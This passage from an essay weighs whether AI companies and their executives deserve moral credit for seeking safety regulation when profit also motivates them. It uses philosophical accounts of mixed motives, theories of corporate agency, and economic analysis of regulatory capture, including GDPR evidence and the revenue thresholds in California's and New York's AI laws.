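Fearnley, whose account relies on hypothetical cases, turns Herman's worry about luck into a measure. She argues that Arpaly and Markovits's view, taken alone, gives moral worth to every overdetermined act in which one of the motives is good, because it doesn't exclude additional motives. Her example is a politician who volunteers at a food bank, partly to relieve suffering and partly because it will look good. If the newspapers planned to call her a hypocrite because her own welfare cuts had driven people to the food bank, she might stay at home. In that case, she volunteered only because her compassion happened to coincide with her career interests.

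Fearnley therefore adds the condition that an agent who does the right thing for the right reasons must also be disposed to do so across a range of normal situations. Once she passes that threshold, she deserves more praise the more normal situations her good motive would survive in.

The word "normal" keeps the test from being impossibly demanding. Fearnley imagines Aisha, who runs a marathon for charity but would have dropped out if she had broken her ankle at the start. Nobody thinks less of her run because of that. Breaking an ankle on the starting line is unusual, so Fearnley excludes it. But journalists quite usually criticise politicians, and we think they ought to scrutinise them, so the hostile story counts. Fearnley gives the same answer to Markovits's example of the rescuer who would have abandoned the strangers to save a dog. Dogs hardly ever need a dangerous rescue at the same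 moment as a group of strangers, so that possibility has no bearing on the actual rescue.

This measure differs from the strength of a motive. Fearnley compares Kirke and Lola, who each give a £500 bonus to charity. Kirke's concern for others has a strength of 50, but his desire to keep the money has a strength of 49, and he paces about for hours before giving. Lola's concern has a strength of only 40, but she is not tempted and gives at once. A theory that judges an act by the strength of the concern behind it would praise Kirke more. Fearnley thinks this is a mistake, because it penalises Lola for having no selfish desire to overcome. The example also counts against treating the battle citation as the highest kind of praise. An executive who agonises over lost profit before backing a safety rule is not obviously better than one who backs it without a struggle.

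Of the four executives, Celia and Dev fail Fearnley's test. Celia would stop supporting the rule if most of the profit disappeared, and Dev is hardly responding to the moral reasons. The verdict on Bruno depends on what is normal in his industry. His duty motive of 6 would keep him supporting the rule if he lost all his profit motive, and even if he then faced an opposing push of 1 unit, but no more. He passes if safety rules seldom cost companies more than that. If they normally do, his support was fragile and he deserves little or no credit.

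How we should judge Alma depends on why her profit motive is 0. She may not care about profit, in which case a change in the market would make no difference to her. Or she may care about profit as much as Bruno does, but face a rule that neither helps nor hurts her company. If so, she would give up in the same situations as he would, and her lack of a profit motive today is not evidence of good character.

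One difficulty with Fearnley's account is that it makes moral credit depend on what usually happens. Two executives could have identical motives but work in different industries, one where safety rules usually raise profits and one where they usually lower them. The first would pass Fearnley's test more easily, although neither cares more about the public. The first executive's support is less of an accident, as Fearnley could reply, but the executive did nothing to make it so, and Herman objected to Henson's account because it gave people credit for favourable circumstances.

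### Praise and blame together

Eichhorn (2024), in *Qualities of will and ambivalent moral worth*, argues that an agent can deserve both praise and blame for the same act, whereas the accounts so far have treated moral worth as something that profit either destroys or leaves alone. Many theories base praise and blame on the quality of the agent's will, such as the concern or malice that the act expresses. Eichhorn points out that one act can express both a commendable will and an objectionable one, and she rejects the idea that the two cancel out and leave only the remainder to judge.

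The idea that good and bad motives cancel out has an odd consequence. Suppose Bruno's second motive is a wish to ruin a competitor, and it is exactly as bad as his sense of duty is good. If the two cancelled out, he would deserve the same response as someone who felt nothing either way and signed the letter of support by mistake. It seems more accurate to give Bruno credit for his conscience and blame him for his malice.

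The drawback of Eichhorn's view is that there may be no overall verdict. Someone deciding whether to give Bruno an award, or which of two executives is the better advocate, wants to know how the praise and the blame compare. On her view, a person can reasonably thank Bruno for his support and reproach him for his spite, but that does not settle whether he should get the award. Her view also has no special implications for profit unless wanting profit is objectionable. If it is not, Bruno, Celia and even Dev deserve whatever praise their concern for duty earns, with no accompanying blame.

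### Weighing the motives

Chan (2025), in *The Moral Worth of Mixed Actions*, proposes reaching an overall verdict by weighing the total goodness of the agent's motives against their total badness. How much each motive counts depends on what the agent wants and how strong the motive is. An act can have moral worth even if the agent also had other motives and the good ones would not have been enough to produce it.

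This last claim separates Chan from almost everyone else in the debate, and it matters most for Celia. Her sense of duty was real, and she would not have backed the rule without it. Her act still does not meet Henson's fitness-report standard, because duty alone would not have been enough to make her act. Chan can say that Celia's act has some moral worth, as long as her profit motive is not bad enough to outweigh her duty. This seems to describe many decent people accurately, since their conscience partly motivates them but they also need some encouragement to act.

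A sufficient good motive doesn't completely protect an act's moral worth either. In Chan's companion paper on indifference, a police officer stops a violent robber mainly to protect a shopkeeper's property, but also from a weak wish to hurt the robber, whose appearance disgusts him. The officer would have done the same without that wish, but Chan thinks it still makes the act somewhat less good.

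Herman's objection to the fitness report is stronger here. Celia acted rightly only because her motives happened to point the same way, and she would have done nothing if the profit had been smaller. Chan has to accept that an act can have moral worth even when it depends on that much luck. He can answer that Celia gets credit for the concern she acted on, and that this concern was no accident, even if she was lucky that her motives together were strong enough to make her act.

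The table lists the verdicts. For Chan, it uses the simplest arithmetic that fits his proposal, with each unit of duty worth +1. These scores illustrate his proposal but are not his own.

| Account | Alma (6, 0) | Bruno (6, 6) | Celia (3, 3) | Dev (1, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latham: duty is the only motive | Yes | No | No | No |
| Henson's battle citation: no other motive helps | Yes, though she fought no battle | No | No | No |
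| Henson's fitness report: duty would be enough alone | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Herman: duty is the motive acted on | Yes | Yes, if he acts on duty and not on profit | No | No |
| Ferguson: duty determines the act | Yes | Yes, if duty determined it | Probably not | Probably not |
| Simmons: the principle makes no exception for profit | Yes, if she would accept a loss | Yes, if he would accept a loss | No | No |
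| Fearnley: duty would hold in a range of normal situations | Probably | Depends on how often such rules cost money | No | No |
| Eichhorn, if wanting profit is objectionable | Praise | Praise and blame | Praise and blame | A little praise, much more blame |
| Chan, if wanting profit is neutral | Yes (+6) | Yes (+6) | Yes (+3) | Slightly (+1) |
| Chan, if profit is as bad as duty is good | Yes (+6) | No (0) | No (0) | No (−5) |

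Everyone agrees that Alma's act has moral worth, at least if she is really indifferent to profit, and that Dev's has little or none. They disagree about Bruno and Celia, who are probably more like the executives in the news.

### What the numbers leave out

The example assumes that motives are separate quantities that a person can add up. Simmons denies this, and Bruno's case shows that even people who accept the assumption need to know more than the totals. The example also makes three other simplifications that affect the verdicts.

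One is that "duty" is a single figure. Tal and Tierney (2023) argue in *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds* that a wish to do right and a concern for the facts that make an act right can each affect the act's moral worth. Consider an executive with 3 units of the wish to do right, 3 units of concern for possible victims of an attack, and no interest in profit. If only the wish to do right counts, her moral motive is too weak to move her to act on its own, and she fails the fitness report just as Celia does. If both count, she has 6 units of moral motivation and passes as easily as Alma. So the verdict on someone with no interest in profit can depend on which motives count as moral.

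The example also treats backing a rule as one yes-or-no decision. In practice, executives choose which rule to back, how strict it should be and who should be exempt. Chan separates such decisions in an everyday case. Duty doesn't determine which haircut a man chooses, but it does require him to pay the barber, and we judge the payment separately. Likewise, an executive may ask for a safety law out of duty and then choose its details for profit. The argument over Anthropic's leaked draft bill was largely about such details. Critics who thought business interests had weakened the draft could consistently believe that the company wanted a law for good reasons.

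Finally, the example gives the motives to individual people. Whether a company can have motives of its own is a separate problem.

### Is wanting profit bad, or only neutral?

Under Chan's proposal, the answer to this question determines whether Bruno's and Celia's acts have any moral worth. Suppose each unit of duty counts for +1, as before, and each unit of the profit motive counts for *v*. An act's score is the strength of duty plus *v* times the strength of the profit motive. Bruno's two motives are equally strong, and so are Celia's, so their scores are positive only if *v* is above −1. Dev's profit motive is six times as strong as his sense of duty, so his score is positive only if *v* is above −1/6. Alma scores 6 whatever *v* is.

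There is a good case for treating an ordinary wish for profit as neutral, since most people want to earn a living and there is nothing shameful in that. In his shopkeeper example, Chan gives the motive of duty a value of +10 and self-interest a value of 0. Kant, as Simmons quotes him, calls the inclination to self-love "equally innocent" with the moral one, and finds evil only in putting self-love ahead of morality.

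But a neutral motive can still be too strong compared with the others. Ross described a man who gives a job to a friend and ignores candidates with much stronger claims, though he wishes them no harm. His wish to please his friend is good, but the act is bad because he cares so little about the injustice. Chan develops this into a principle of proportionality: an act is worse the more the agent's concerns are out of proportion to what matters. In Chan's illustration, a shopkeeper whose motives of duty and self-interest are equally strong loses 1 point for caring too little about duty. He scores +9 if he acts only from duty and −1 if he acts only from self-interest.

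If Bruno and Celia each lost 1 point in the same way, they would score +5 and +2. Dev has only 1 point, and his concerns are much further out of proportion than theirs. Any penalty greater than 1 would make his act bad overall, even though the rule is right and neither of his motives is bad. This seems a fair verdict on an executive who believes a technology could kill large numbers of people and gives that danger one-sixth of the weight he gives earnings.

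"Profit" also covers several different wishes, and on Chan's proposal it matters what each wish is for. An executive may want the company to survive because people depend on it for their jobs. That wish is harmless and perhaps good. Ross thought two good motives were better than one, and suggested values of +10 for an act done from duty, +8 for one done from love and +18 for one done from both. If Bruno's 6 units were concern for his employees, and each were worth +½, he would score 9 and do better than Alma.

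A wish to hobble rivals has a different object, because it aims at a setback for someone else. It resembles the police officer's wish to hurt the robber. But there are several reasons why an executive might want a rule that raises rivals' costs:

- The executive may want competitors to suffer for its own sake. This is malice, and the fact that the rule is right does not excuse it.
- The executive may want the competitors' customers, and see the rule as a way to get them. Every company that improves its product also hopes to take customers from someone, so the aim is ordinary. What makes this case worse is the method, which relies on the government's power to burden a rival instead of on offering something better.
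- The executive may believe that the competitors are reckless, and want the rule to slow them down before they cause a disaster. This is a wish to prevent harm, and belongs with duty even though the rivals would dislike the result just as much.

The table shows how much the scores change with the object of the profit motive. The values of *v* are again only illustrative and don't include any penalty for disproportion.

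| What the executive wants for the company | Value per unit (*v*) | Alma | Bruno | Celia | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To keep its employees in work | +½ | 6 | 9 | 4½ | 4 |
| To stay profitable | 0 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| To win customers by burdening rivals | −½ | 6 | 3 | 1½ | −2 |
| To see rivals ruined | −2 | 6 | −6 | −3 | −11 |

The last line shows a weakness in simple addition. Bruno scores worse than Celia because he has more malice, although he would have backed the rule from duty alone and she would not. Henson would see that difference at once, and Eichhorn could record it by giving Bruno more praise as well as more blame. Chan could say that Bruno's greater malice does make his act worse. That is believable as a judgment of the act as a whole, but less so as a judgment of whether Bruno can be relied on to do right when he has no enemy to hurt.

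Amodei's plan for pacing "without sacrificing commercial advantage" could be meant to help Anthropic survive or to hold back its rivals. If he wants Anthropic to stay in business while every frontier developer slows down, his commercial motive is close to neutral, and on Chan's view it takes little or nothing away from a sincere concern for safety. If he wants limits that would stop competitors from catching up, his motive is worse, and only a stronger concern for safety would outweigh it.

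## Can a company, and not just its leaders, deserve moral credit?

Alma, Bruno, Celia and Dev each had their own motives, but requests for AI regulation usually come from companies. A founder may sincerely fear what AI could do, while the investors want market share, the lobbyists want a bill that can pass and the directors want to avoid lawsuits. If they all approve the same letter to Congress, it is hard to say whose motive is behind it. Anthropic's advocacy in 2026 raises this problem. Amodei wrote the essays on pacing under his own name, but the draft bill that leaked in October came from Anthropic, which asked for less in it than he had asked for in the essays. Someone who admires Amodei's motives can still ask what Anthropic's were, or whether a company can have motives at all.

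### Decisions that belong to the group

The American philosopher Peter French argued in 1979 that a company can have intentions distinct from those of its directors. He based this on the company's internal decision-making structure, which consists of its lines of authority and its rules for recognising a decision as the company's own. On this view, a manager's wish to support a safety bill becomes the company's intention only after the company adopts it through that structure. List and Pettit likewise hold in *Group agency* that some groups are agents over and above their members.

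A group's decision can differ from what most of its members want, as a hypothetical vote shows. Three directors agree that their company should back a bill only if the danger it addresses is serious and the bill would reduce that danger.

| Director | Is the danger serious? | Would the bill reduce it? | Should the company back the bill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
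| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the directors vote directly on the last question, the company opposes the bill. But List and Pettit describe a premise-based procedure, in which members vote on the premises and the conclusion follows by logic. Under that procedure the company backs the bill, although two of its three directors think it shouldn't. Asking each director in private would not reveal why the company supported the bill, because part of the explanation is how the board decides.

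### The problem of goodwill

In *Corporate Moral Credit*, Grant Rozeboom, a philosopher of business ethics, assumes that companies can be responsible for what they do and asks when they deserve credit for it. One of his examples is the software company Salesforce, which responded to the Black Lives Matter movement by promising, among other measures, to double its number of Black leaders and spend $100 million on Black-owned businesses and suppliers. Even if this was the right thing to do, a cynic may suspect that Salesforce wanted only to avoid the consequences of looking indifferent. If the cynic is right, people have less reason to trust or thank the company.

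Arpaly and Markovits hold that an agent earns moral credit by acting for the reasons that make an act right. On that view, companies could earn credit fairly easily, because most theories of group agency allow a company to act for a reason such as fairness. Rozeboom thinks that to deserve full credit, an agent must also act from goodwill towards the people involved. He follows the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who explained moral responsibility through attitudes such as gratitude and resentment, which we feel when other people's acts show goodwill or ill will towards us.

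His main example compares two women who both help a stranger because the stranger needs it. Charity enjoys helping the way other people enjoy baking or gardening, and is not particularly concerned about the people she helps. Carey does not enjoy helping for its own sake, but she cares about the people she meets. Rozeboom gives Charity a little credit and Carey much more. Charity treats the stranger as a chance to do something she enjoys, and she would go wrong where a person would be better off without her help. Rozeboom (2017) had already defended this view for individuals in *The Motives for Moral Credit*, arguing that attitudes such as respect and care for others come before responsiveness to moral reasons. A frontier developer could resemble Charity if its staff loved safety research as a technical puzzle and gave little thought to the people an accident would hurt.

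This makes it harder for companies to deserve credit. Respect and care normally involve feelings, such as guilt at having wronged someone or relief at seeing them safe, and a company has no feelings.

### Concern built into procedures

Rozeboom answers this question in three steps. He first asks what goodwill adds to a motive, and says it adds direct concern. Carey shows direct concern because she takes the stranger into account for the stranger's own sake, whether or not this serves any of her other aims.

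Rozeboom then argues that direct concern depends on how people deliberate. To respect someone is, among other things, to treat her decisions about her own life as a strong reason not to interfere, keep track of those decisions, and let her speak before making a choice that affects those decisions. To care about someone is to understand how one's acts will affect her, watch for threats to her well-being, and want to remove them for her sake. People's feelings are usually a sign that they deliberate in this way. Rozeboom thinks we value feelings for that reason when we give credit, and that an agent without feelings could still qualify.

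The last step in the argument is that a company's procedures can give it the kind of concern that matters for moral credit. Rozeboom imagines a dairy company developing a new cheese. It checks whether people can eat the usual amount as part of a healthy diet, whether the packaging encourages them to eat too much, and whether the farms that supply it pollute their water. It also has a rule against seriously considering any plan that would significantly harm these people, unless the harm is necessary to spare others comparable harm. If the company reliably follows these procedures, it has the relevant concern.

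More surprisingly, nobody at the company needs to share this concern. In another of Rozeboom's examples, a company adopts a rule that protects its contractors' freedom to run their own lives. The chief executive likes the rule because it may encourage innovation, the finance chief likes it because fewer contractors will leave, and the employees follow it to earn their bonuses. Rozeboom still thinks the company can respect its contractors. However, the rule must be in force. Employees may sometimes break it, but if they can do so openly without penalty, it is not one of the company's procedures.

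A company's good procedures also earn it no credit for an act they did not influence. Rozeboom would ask which procedures led directly to the act, and which ones the company used to make sure it was carried out. Both sets of procedures must show concern for others, but the company can also want profit or an advantage over its competitors and still deserve credit.

Rozeboom does not say how large a part concern must play in motivating a company, so the dispute over mixed motives also applies to companies. One company's safety procedures might be enough to make it back a safety rule, as duty would be enough for Bruno. Another company might also need a favourable sales forecast, as Celia needs profit. Rozeboom's account gives both companies some claim to credit but does not settle how much.

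The concern must also suit the people it is for. Rozeboom mentions the office-sharing company WeWork, which imposed vegetarian policies on its employees for the sake of the climate and their health. The company may have been concerned for them, but it failed to respect their choices. An AI company that hid a danger from the public to avoid alarming people would have a similar fault.

### Can a company be a moral agent?

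*Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* argues that theories like these confuse agents we can describe as having intentions with moral agents. It may be useful to say that a company intends something, but we can also say that a chess computer intends to answer a move, and nobody thinks the computer is a moral agent. Building moral rules into a company's procedures would not make it one either. A robot programmed to obey moral rules would still have no self-awareness or free will, and the rules would merely describe how it behaves. On this view, a company has no moral motives to assess, and "Anthropic wants safety" can only be a loose way of talking about people.

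Rozeboom would reply that moral credit depends on goodwill, and that acting from direct concern for others is enough to meet that requirement. He sees no reason to require self-awareness as well. He also denies that a company able to earn moral credit must have the rights of a person, since those rights may depend on being able to suffer and to feel betrayed.

The robot is a good objection to giving moral credit to a company with a fixed rulebook. But boards also review their rules, notice bad results and change course, so a company governs its own conduct, which the robot does not. It does this entirely through people, though, and anyone who thinks moral agency requires a conscious mind will credit those people instead. Such a critic can still use much of Rozeboom's account, because a company's procedures are evidence of what the people who wrote and kept them were willing to put ahead of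 profit.

Another worry is that a company can too easily lose a concern that none of its executives share. If they adopted the rule for contractors only because it reduced turnover, they could repeal it when it stopped doing so. Rozeboom answers that the company would then have different motives, and that an agent's present motives can earn credit even if they would be easy to change. He compares the company to children who learn to care about others under threat of punishment and later care without it. But those children no longer need the threat, while the executives still judge the rule by its effect on costs. It is hard to see the company's concern as independent of profit if the executives will keep the rule only while it is profitable.

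### Sincerity and reputation washing

Companies that ask for regulation also make public statements about their values, and critics often accuse them of doing so to improve their image. Rozeboom (2025), in *Corporate Sincerity*, calls this reputation washing and offers a test for it. A company is sincere if it means people to understand its statement or act as expressing a value, and if that value guides the statement or act through the company's deliberation. A company can be sincere and still gain from what it says. It is insincere if it makes the statement for other reasons and the value it professes does not guide what it does.

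Rozeboom's example is Starbucks, which supports gay and transgender rights every Pride Month. It lobbied the US Senate for the Respect for Marriage Act, which protects same-sex marriage, but it also sells expensive coloured drinks for the occasion, and critics have accused it of neglecting the needs of its part-time gay and transgender employees. Since the test applies to particular statements and acts, Starbucks could have been sincere when it lobbied the Senate and insincere when it sold the drinks.

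The same is true of an AI company. Suppose its chief executive calls for strict testing in a speech, and its lobbyists then try to weaken a testing bill because they were told to keep compliance costs low. If the company approved the speech to help with recruiting and chose its position on the bill to save money, the company was not sincere, even if its chief executive and founder were.

Anthropic's leaked draft is harder to judge because Cimino and Hashim explained its limits differently. On Rozeboom's account, the draft's sincerity depends on how Anthropic chose the terms. The draft could still have expressed a sincere concern for safety if Anthropic's staff left out automated research because they could not yet define it. If they left it out because a rule on it would have slowed Anthropic's own research, they did so for commercial reasons, although they may have written the rest of the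 bill out of concern for the public.

### Safety in the companies' governance

Rozeboom describes how a company could have good motives, without judging how many real companies do. Applied to a frontier developer, his account suggests looking for four things:

- Before the company takes a position on a bill, staff without sales targets report whom the bill would protect and from what. The company does not ask for weaker protection merely to save money, and it records any exceptions.
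- Directors who do not profit from a higher share price see these positions and can overrule them.
- The charter requires directors to consider the public when they decide what laws to ask for, even if the result is less profitable.
- The company spends money and staff time on provisions that would bind the company itself, as well as on those that would mainly burden its rivals.

Anthropic's charter partly meets the third. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people its conduct affects and with its stated public purpose. That purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The directors may therefore back a rule that would cost the company money, but the charter does not oblige them to. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce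 the balance, so the charter gives the people a safety rule would protect no way to enforce it themselves.

Anthropic also created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, and designed it to choose a growing number of directors and eventually most of the board. This comes closer to the second item on the list, although the trustees can influence a lobbying position only indirectly, because their main power is to choose directors. Under the terms Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Critics add that Anthropic has not published its agreement with investors, so outsiders cannot tell whether the directors chosen by the Trust could dismiss the chief executive. They also question the Trust's choice of Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, because they see little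 sign that he is particularly concerned about catastrophic risks from AI.

OpenAI has a stricter written duty. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has been able to appoint and remove the directors of the public benefit corporation that runs the business. Under terms agreed with Delaware's attorney general, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not its shareholders' profits, when deciding questions of safety and security. A committee of the Foundation can halt the release of a model.

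If directors followed that duty whenever they decided what to say about a safety bill, OpenAI would have a good claim to the kind of motive that Rozeboom describes. But it is unclear whether the duty applies to those decisions. The directors could treat the release of a model as a safety question and a state bill as a matter for the lobbyists. The Foundation is also not fully independent of the business, since it owns a large share of the company and the restructuring let most of its directors sit on both boards.

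OpenAI's history also gives critics reason to doubt how much formal powers matter. In November 2023 its nonprofit board dismissed Altman. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered to hire him and the staff who wanted to follow him, and within five days he was chief executive again. Some critics conclude from this that training frontier models costs so much that only companies that behave like profit-maximisers can raise the money, whatever their charters say. If they are right, a company's written procedures are not the ones it follows when a great deal of money is at stake.

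Critics make a similar charge about Anthropic's lobbying on SB 1047. One alleges that the interests of Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power, influenced the company's objections to a provision on checking cloud customers' identities. If so, Anthropic deserves no credit for those objections, even if they were right, because they came from a wish to please an investor. But this would not show what motivated its other positions on the bill.

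The same critic reports that people familiar with the leadership's thinking described the wording of Anthropic's scaling policy, its main set of internal safety rules, as irrelevant to the company's real decisions. This evidence is weak because it is anonymous and second-hand, but it is the right kind to look for. A policy that leaders feel free to ignore is not one of the company's procedures in Rozeboom's sense.

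The new forms of oversight from 2026 do not fill this gap. Anthropic's outside evaluators and the board committees in the White House accord are meant to check models and safety practices, and have no stated role in choosing which laws a company asks for. The public can read about who may stop a release but knows much less about who decided to oppose a bill and why. So the case for crediting some leaders, who have explained their reasons at length, is stronger than the case for crediting the companies.

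### Is it worth asking?

Andrew Stark thought business ethicists worried too much about motives. In a 1993 article for the Harvard Business Review, *What's the Matter with Business Ethics?*, he complained that many treated a motive as either altruistic or self-interested, never both. Svanberg and Svanberg (2022), in *The Anti-Egoist Perspective in Business Ethics and its Anti-Business Manifestations*, quote his summary of the result, that business ethics means "acting within business for non-business reasons". Stark thought managers could make little use of such advice because they needed help with hard cases and with doing right under pressure from competitors.

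Berkey, in *What Should Business Ethics Be?*, replies that an obligation still holds even if managers would refuse to meet it. He borrows the philosopher Joseph Heath's example of a doctor who could earn a lot of money by performing an unnecessary operation. Nobody thinks the doctor's wish for money casts doubt on the duty not to operate. Berkey also agrees with Heath that Stark confuses managers' own interests with their companies' profits. The two can conflict, for example if a lobbyist earns a bonus for defeating a bill that would have helped the company.

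Berkey's reply shows that ethics can require companies to do things that are bad for business, but not that outsiders should care about a company's motives when it has already done the right thing.

Svanberg and Svanberg go further than Stark. They examined thirty business ethics books, almost everything available in their university libraries, and concluded that most of the writers were prejudiced against the profit motive. They say they favour a form of ethical egoism, so other readers might have judged the books differently. Even if they are right, their defence of profit does not cover everything a company might gain from regulation. They define the profit motive as a desire to make money by creating valuable goods and services. An AI company that wants a law because it would burden a rival is trying to make money in another way.

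Stark's complaint is strongest against people who think any wish for profit spoils a good act. Di Norcia and Tigner (2000), in *Mixed Motives and Ethical Decisions in Business*, avoid that mistake by treating a mix of economic and ethical motives as normal in a large organisation. They propose judging a decision first by how well its motives fit sound ethical values, and then by whether the moral motives were effective, meaning that they led to ethical conduct and good results.

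The second step is useful for judging a company's advocacy. A company might want both a safer industry and a larger market share. Its concern for safety was effective if it led the company to accept a costly testing rule that it would otherwise have fought. If the company supported only provisions that its commercial staff would have chosen anyway, its concern may be real but has had no visible effect on what it asks for.

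Rozeboom cares about companies' motives because people depend on companies and have to decide how far to trust them. In his example, a campaigner asks several companies to share the cost of cleaning up a river they once polluted. Only Papyrus, a paper manufacturer, agrees, and it pays for the whole job even when the work costs more than expected.

Suppose Papyrus acted only to improve its local reputation so that it could recruit and keep better employees. Rozeboom thinks the campaigner may still feel some gratitude and may have practical reasons to praise the company in public. But the campaigner should be almost as guarded as before, and slow to trust Papyrus as a partner in future projects. If instead procedures that embody concern for the residents guided the decision, the campaigner can praise Papyrus more freely and trust it more readily.

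Papyrus's selfish motive resembles a benefit that Amodei has acknowledged, which is that Anthropic's reputation for responsible practices attracts recruits. When any AI company supports a good bill for such a reason, legislators could follow the campaigner's example by accepting its help and thanking it, without letting it write the next bill or assuming that it will stay on their side when a rule becomes expensive.

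However, Rozeboom's account makes credit a less reliable guide to trust than the river example suggests. He holds that a company can deserve credit for its present motives even if they would be easy to change. A legislator negotiating a law needs to know whether the company will still support it in three years, after a change of board or a bad quarter. For that purpose, who has the power to rewrite the company's procedures matters more than whether they now embody concern for the public.

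## Would the proposed rules benefit the companies that ask for them?

Doubts about a company's motives usually begin with the belief that it stands to gain. After Amodei called for regulation on *60 Minutes*, Reason's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* argued that only Anthropic and other well-funded companies would benefit, because they can afford to comply and newcomers cannot. This economic claim could be false even if Amodei hoped for that result. A duty to publish safety procedures costs a huge company almost nothing and might hold back a smaller one, but an order not to release its best model could cost the huge company billions.

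### How a company can profit from regulation

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that an industry usually seeks and obtains its own regulation, which then works mainly to its advantage. A government can pay subsidies, keep newcomers out, hold back substitutes and fix prices, and an industry can offer votes and money in return. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies this to technology. A badly designed restriction gives a few large companies a big benefit each and spreads the cost over everyone else, so the large companies have far more reason to lobby. Stigler allowed for exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, so his theory cannot show by itself that a particular AI rule would benefit the companies that ask for it.

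A rule can also help some companies in an industry at the expense of others. Steven Salop and David Scheffman (1983) called this raising rivals' costs, which means gaining an advantage by making competitors' costs rise more than one's own. Suppose a large company sells 100 million subscriptions a month. A new rule adds $1 to its cost per subscription and $4 to the cost of its smaller rivals, which raise their prices. If the large company can then charge $2 more without losing customers, it makes an extra $1 on each subscription, or $100 million a month. If it can charge only 50 cents more, it makes $50 million a month less than before, even though its rivals' costs rose more. So critics have to show that the large company would win enough customers, or raise its prices enough, to cover its own added costs, and not just that the rule is harder on small companies.

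Bruce Yandle, another economist, described in 1983 how people with moral motives and people seeking profit can support the same law. In his example, Baptists support a ban on Sunday alcohol sales because they think Sunday drinking is wrong, and bootleggers support it because it closes their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, and the two groups never have to meet. The investor Marc Andreessen applied the comparison to AI in 2023, casting executives who would profit from government protection as the bootleggers. In Yandle's example, however, the two motives belong to separate groups, while an executive with mixed motives, like Bruno or Celia, would have both.

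### Who can afford a fixed cost?

Sacks bases his accusation of regulatory capture on fixed costs, which stay the same however much a company sells. In the post that VandeHei and Allen quote, he adds that a laboratory with a single family of models can absorb these costs most easily, and that the approach "does not work at all" for the many small models that businesses are customising.

His argument holds arithmetically if every company has to pay. Suppose complying with a rule costs any company $10 million a year. One company has revenue of $17 billion a quarter, or $68 billion a year, and a start-up has revenue of $50 million a year. The table adds a challenger with annual revenue of $600 million and shows the effect of exempting companies with revenue of $500 million or less.

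| Company | Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost as a share of revenue, small companies exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest company | $68 billion | 0.015% | 0.015% |
| Challenger | $600 million | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Start-up | $50 million | 20% | 0% |

Without the exemption, the start-up's burden is 1,360 times the largest company's. With it, the start-up pays nothing and has a small advantage over the other two companies. The challenger then has the best reason to complain, because its burden is still more than 100 times the largest company's. A company just below the exemption threshold would also have to spend $10 million to grow past it.

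Even a heavy fixed cost may do little to raise the largest company's profit. It gives surviving rivals no direct reason to raise their prices, because serving one more customer costs them the same as before. The largest company gains mainly if some rivals close or never start. If the start-up in the table closed and all its customers moved to the largest company, that company's revenue would grow by less than 0.1%. Sacks's argument is therefore more convincing about start-ups that might have become serious competitors than about start-ups as they are now, but nobody can say in advance which start-ups would grow that much.

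### What happened under European privacy law

AI safety laws are too new for their effects on competition to be clear, so economists have to look to other fields. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, took effect in May 2018 and covers organisations of almost every size.

Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg (2023) recorded which outside suppliers more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement, before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. A week after it took effect, websites were using 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. Most of that increase came from Google and Facebook gaining relative share. Both changes had faded overall by the end of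 2018, but they lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely.

Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 and found that GDPR drove out about a third of the apps available, while the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Their economic model suggested that, in the long run, consumers lost about a third of the benefit they got from apps. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman (2021) compared technology start-ups in Europe and the United States and found that, after the law took effect, the European ones raised less money, in fewer deals, relative to the American ones.

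These studies make it plausible that a safety law could unintentionally strengthen large companies. They do not show that Google or Facebook made more money because of GDPR, since a company's share of a market can grow while the market shrinks. Their findings also apply best to laws that cover nearly everybody. Even an app written by two people had to comply with GDPR, whereas the American AI laws cover very few companies.

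### Which companies do the AI laws cover?

California's SB 53 covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Its main duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers that earn more than $500 million a year. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, such as reporting serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act also uses a $500 million revenue threshold. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults*, notes that Amodei presents both laws as examples of how to protect smaller companies.

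The start-up in the table would escape the main duties in California and New York, which is the best reply to Sacks as far as those laws are concerned. But Frazier reports that start-ups dispute that the revenue threshold frees them from higher costs. Their costs could still rise if customers demanded the same safety paperwork from a small supplier as the law requires of a large one. They could also rise if a regulator counted a large model's original training against a start-up that had only fine-tuned it, because the start-up might then be treated as the developer of a frontier model.

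Sacks has a better case against Anthropic's leaked draft bill. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the draft set the threshold for frontier models at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. Sacks wrote in October that some of the draft's ideas might be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said on 30 November that the leading models were at roughly 10²⁷ operations, about 100 times a 10²⁵ threshold.

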